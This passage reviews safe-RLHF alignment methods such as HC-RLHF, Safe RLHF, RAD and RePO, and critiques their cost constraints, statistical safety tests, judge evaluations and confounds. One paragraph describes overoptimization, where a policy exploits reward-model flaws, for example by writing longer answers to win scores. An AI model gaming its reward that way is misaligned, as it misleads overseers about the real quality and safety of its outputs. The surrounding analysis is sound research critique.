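The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B illustrates compensation. Its average cost is well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses have costs above zero. RePO did better on both models, but 4% to 9% of responses still had costs above zero, so the finished models did not fully meet the per-response constraint used as a target in training. RePO also has no held-out safety test.

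### Constraining the whole cost distribution

Chittepu and Niekum, who both worked on HC-RLHF, returned to the problem in 2026 with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They and their colleagues argue that an average is a poor safety measure when rare outcomes can be catastrophic. RAD instead compares the trained policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the supervised reference model.

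The comparison uses quantiles. Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.9) is the boundary of the worst 10%. Ideally the trained policy would have a lower cost than the reference at every quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. RAD trains toward it with the constraint

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where κ was 10 in the experiments. The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters most. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while a weighting called CVaR counts only the worst 10% of responses.

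The constraint is weaker than dominance because it adds up the policy's improvements over the reference and ignores the quantiles where the policy is worse. With equal weights, a policy could lower most of its costs by 11 points, make its worst 1% of responses far more harmful, and still satisfy the constraint. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that the policy be no worse than the reference at any quantile with nonzero weight. Chittepu and colleagues report that reversals, where the policy is worse than the reference, typically approach zero as training converges.

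The HC-RLHF researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The cost model scored the responses to BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged which model was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| RAD weighting | Safe responses on BeaverTails (Safe RLHF: 93%) | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
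|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| VaR (costs near the 90th percentile) | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear (rising weights) | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Power (rising weights) | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential (rising weights) | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| Wang (rising weights) | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% |

Equal weights did not beat Safe RLHF on either measure, and VaR produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF. The Wang version roughly tied with it on HarmBench. CVaR had the highest share of safe responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. The reward model rated responses from the CVaR, linear and VaR versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. The power weighting had the clearest lead over Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.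 Emphasizing the worst responses seems to help, but only by a few percentage points and not with every weighting.

RAD has no held-out test either, but Theorem 4.2 doesn't prevent a developer from training with RAD or RePO and then running one. The test could also measure something other than average cost, such as the share of responses above a harm limit. Each response would count as 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality would apply without capping. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.7 percentage points. If 3% of the sampled responses were over the limit, the upper bound would be 4.7%. No finite sample could show that every response is safe. Even if none of the 4,000 were over the limit, an exact calculation at the same 90% confidence would show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 responses are over it.

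## Judging the reported results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained each of three base models with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. Most of their results compare the finished models' responses. Two smaller experiments test whether the models stay within the threshold.

### Scores from the trained reward and cost models

The Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF versions of each model answered prompts from the test split of the preference data, and the trained reward and cost models scored the answers. A response counted as safe if its cost was below zero. When both responses were safe, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward in 70.21% of cases for Llama 3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe on all three base models. That share was nearly the same whether HC-RLHF had the higher or lower reward,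 so its reward did not come from responses the cost model rated unsafe.

These scores are weak evidence of quality because both methods trained against the same two models that produced the scores, and may have exploited those models' mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores long answers higher regardless of content. A policy that learned to write longer answers would then win most comparisons, even on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called overoptimization, in their appendix. A high win rate shows that HC-RLHF raised the reward model's scores more than Safe RLHF did, but people might not prefer its answers.

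Dai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training separate "unified" reward and cost models for evaluation only. The reward model ranks 73.95% of test pairs correctly, and the cost model 70.44%. Both were trained on the same pool of annotations as the models used in training, so they may share some of those models' errors. They are public, however, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used them to evaluate LARA, a method that steers a frozen model as it generates text. Scoring the HC-RLHF responses with them would be an easy check.

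### Verdicts from a GPT judge

A judge that was not used in training gives better evidence. Chittepu and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge in their main text but gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in the appendix. The judge read a prompt with two responses in random order and scored both.

One set of prompts came from the Safe RLHF team's code repository and covers eight categories of harm, such as crime, privacy and social bias. The reported percentages imply that it has 83 prompts. For the other comparisons the team sampled 100 unseen test prompts and asked the judge about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The table gives HC-RLHF's results against Safe RLHF:

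| Base model | Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safety prompts | 27.71% | 55.42% | 16.87% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Safety prompts | 34.94% | 44.58% | 20.48% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.10 |

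The p-values, which are not from the paper, come from a two-sided sign test. The test drops ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining cases at least as unevenly. On Llama's safety prompts, for example, HC-RLHF won 23 times and lost 14, and 37 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time.

The helpfulness gains are clear on both models. The differences in harmlessness and on the safety prompts all favor HC-RLHF, but none is significant at the 5% level. Pooling the two models gives 95 wins and 62 losses on harmlessness (p ≈ 0.01), but both models probably answered the same prompts, so the results aren't independent. HC-RLHF is probably somewhat less harmful by this judge's ratings, but the samples were too small to be sure. If the true rates match those observed for Llama, a test with 200 prompts would have had about an 80% chance of reaching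 significance.

Chittepu and colleagues also break down Llama's results on the safety prompts by category and report that HC-RLHF did at least as well as Safe RLHF in all eight. The breakdown adds little because the 37 decided prompts average fewer than five per category.

The sign test accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Each comparison appears to use one trained model per method, and another training run could give a different result. In the RAD experiments, win rates against Safe RLHF on HarmBench had standard deviations across seeds of 1.7 to 10.6 percentage points. HC-RLHF's leads on harmlessness are 16 and 17 points.

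### Does the judge separate harmlessness from helpfulness?

Both methods also faced the supervised model they started from. The figures are percentages of wins, ties and losses:

| Base model | Comparison | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safety prompts | 62.65 / 31.33 / 6.02 | 72.29 / 20.48 / 7.23 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 76 / 8 / 16 | 87 / 2 / 11 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 77 / 17 / 6 | 85 / 8 / 7 |
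| Qwen2.5-3B | Safety prompts | 54.22 / 34.94 / 10.84 | 79.52 / 14.46 / 6.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 73 / 13 / 14 | 87 / 1 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 61 / 30 / 9 | 81 / 8 / 11 |

On harmlessness, HC-RLHF beat the supervised model more often than Safe RLHF did because it had fewer ties, but it also lost slightly more often.

The judge's instructions may explain this. Under the harmlessness prompt, the judge should give a higher score to the response that follows the user's instructions and is harmless, and a response that is already safe should aim to be more helpful. So if both responses are safe, the more helpful one should get the higher harmlessness score. For the 83 safety prompts, the judge is instructed to give one overall score for harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, with priority for harmlessness.

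The LARA experiments suggest that the judge adds to the problem. Chittepu and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately from 1 to 10. Across all the methods they tested, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 between the unified reward and cost models. They conclude that gpt-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities, and recommend using the reward and cost models to judge whether a method meets its safety constraint. Some of HC-RLHF's harmlessness wins may therefore reflect its helpfulness.

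The two qualities may also really be correlated on prompts like these. Li and colleagues argue that they are, because a model they trained for reward alone, with no cost model, still had a 60.7% win rate on harmlessness against the supervised model. Under either explanation, a win on harmlessness is poor evidence that the safety constraint caused the improvement.

HC-RLHF's evaluation includes no human judgments. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people compare their final model with Alpaca-7B, and they reported the results as Elo scores, a rating scale based on pairwise wins. Both found large improvements, but the sizes differed. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 245 points in helpfulness and 268 in harmlessness, while people's gave 364 and 238. In that evaluation, GPT-4 also had to compare the two responses before scoring them, while HC-RLHF's judge gave its scores first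 and explained them afterwards.

### Thirty trials at a threshold of zero

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, their smallest model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each trial used a training set of 1,000 data points, drawn by bootstrap resampling (random sampling with replacement from the existing data). The team then checked each returned model on a large held-out dataset and found all 30 safe.

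If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095,

so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just inside the 10% that δ allows. With fewer than 29 trials, even a perfect record would have left the bound above 10%.

A more serious limitation is that every candidate passed the safety test, so an algorithm without the test would have returned the same 30 models and had the same failure rate of zero. The experiment is evidence that training under the stricter limit reliably produces models with an average cost below zero. This may not be difficult, since the supervised model's average cost was already close to zero in the laboratory's later experiments. Chittepu and colleagues do not report a failure rate for Safe RLHF in this experiment, and it might also have been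 zero.

Testing the guarantee properly requires candidates that are slightly over the limit. Without any more training, a researcher could take a finished model, measure its average cost on a very large sample, and set τ just below that average, so the model is slightly unsafe. They could then draw 1,000 safety sets, run the test on each, and count the passes. The model should pass no more than about 10% of the time. A clearly higher rate would mean that the t-test's normality assumption is not good enough for these costs.

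### Five thresholds, one trial each

The second experiment used Llama 3.2-3B with thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. On a large held-out dataset, Safe RLHF met the first three but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

Chittepu and colleagues ran one trial per threshold and acknowledge that this is too few to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. It is also too few to establish HC-RLHF's. At 95% confidence, one safe result is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, and one unsafe result with any rate of at least 5%. The methods differed at only two thresholds, and if they were equally likely to fail, both differences would favor the same method half the time by chance.

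The interpretation of this result also depends on how the team set up Safe RLHF, which is unclear from the paper. They may have trained one Safe RLHF model with a limit of zero and compared it with all five thresholds. A single model with an average cost between −7 and −9 would produce exactly this pattern, but it would not have been trained to meet the limits it missed. If they instead retrained Safe RLHF for each threshold, a few misses would still be unsurprising, because Safe RLHF tends to produce a model with a cost near the limit, while HC-RLHF is designed to keep the cost well below it.

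The paper doesn't report whether all five HC-RLHF models passed their safety tests. It also doesn't give the rewards at different thresholds, so readers can't tell how much helpfulness the model lost as the threshold moved from 0 to −12.

### What produced the gains?

The safety test does not change the model, so it cannot have improved the responses. It can raise the average quality of released models only by rejecting bad ones, and no rejection has been reported.

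The stricter constraint plausibly explains the lower costs, but it is unlikely to explain the higher rewards. Any policy that satisfies mean(C) + K · SD(C) ≤ τ also satisfies mean(C) ≤ τ. HC-RLHF therefore chooses from a subset of the policies open to Safe RLHF, so with perfect training and the same KL penalty, Safe RLHF should do at least as well on the training objective. HC-RLHF's 92.2% win rate on reward suggests that something else differed between the two training runs.

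The most likely difference is the optimizer. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE, and Safe RLHF probably used PPO with its critics. Chittepu and colleagues call the constraint the key distinction between the methods and do not state which optimizer their Safe RLHF runs used, but they built on the Safe RLHF team's code and kept its settings, which suggests PPO. The RAD paper used the same code and confirms that its own Safe RLHF runs trained a critic. The HC-RLHF paper notes that PPO is very sensitive to its settings, and Dai and colleagues chose theirs for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the baseline may have been badly tuned for models of 1.5 to 3 billion.

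The KL penalty differs too. Safe RLHF adds half of it to the reward and half to the cost, so that, before a final rescaling, its objective for each response is

r − λC − β · (1 + λ)/2 · log(π / π_ref).

HC-RLHF puts the whole penalty for moving away from the supervised model into the reward, where its weight is β for any λ. Safe RLHF gives the penalty the same weight when λ = 1 but twice that weight when λ = 3, which would limit the reward it achieves.

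Finally, the baseline differs somewhat from the published Safe RLHF. It uses HC-RLHF's cost model, which lacks the loss terms for safe and unsafe labels. Sharing a cost model allows a more controlled comparison of the constraints, but Dai and colleagues consider those terms crucial to their method. They also collected new prompts by attacking their own models before the second and third rounds of training, whereas the HC-RLHF experiments used an existing dataset.

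### The missing comparison

Setting K to zero in HC-RLHF's code would give Safe RLHF's constraint with HC-RLHF's optimizer. This makes it easy to separate the possible causes by training three versions of the same model, all with REINFORCE and the same KL penalty:

1. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, set at τ.
2. The same kind of limit, set far enough below τ that the average cost matches HC-RLHF's.
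3. HC-RLHF's limit on the average plus K standard deviations.

Each version would need to be trained with several random seeds, and every finished model would take the same safety test. If the first version were as helpful as HC-RLHF, the optimizer would explain most of the reported gain in helpfulness. The second version matters most for judging the method. If it passed the test as often as HC-RLHF and were equally helpful, a developer could get the same result by training Safe RLHF with a lower limit and then testing it, and the standard deviation term would be unnecessary. HC-RLHF's constraint would be worth its extra complexity if it produced fewer very harmful responses at the same average cost, or if K saved developers from finding a suitable lower limit by trial and error.

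The closest published result is the RAD paper's Safe RLHF baseline with a cost limit of −10. In that baseline, 93% of responses were safe, compared with 97% to 98% for HC-RLHF on the same base model in 2025. These percentages are not directly comparable because the two papers may have used different cost models with different zero points.

### Replication and later use

As of December 2026, no replication of the HC-RLHF experiments appears to have been published, although the code is public. Later papers, including those from the same laboratory, have used Safe RLHF as their baseline instead. The RAD and LARA papers both cite HC-RLHF without running it. In the LARA experiments on Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method tested, according to both the unified models and gpt-4o-mini.

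Li and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF, along with two other baselines. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares a fixed-penalty method with Safe RLHF and two variants of SACPO, a stepwise method. People judged the responses to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, and the new method's win rates against Safe RLHF were 54.4% on helpfulness and 59.5% on harmlessness. If every comparison had a winner, 54.4% is about three standard errors above an even split. HC-RLHF won about 60% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner, but this was not statistically significant because its samples were much smaller.
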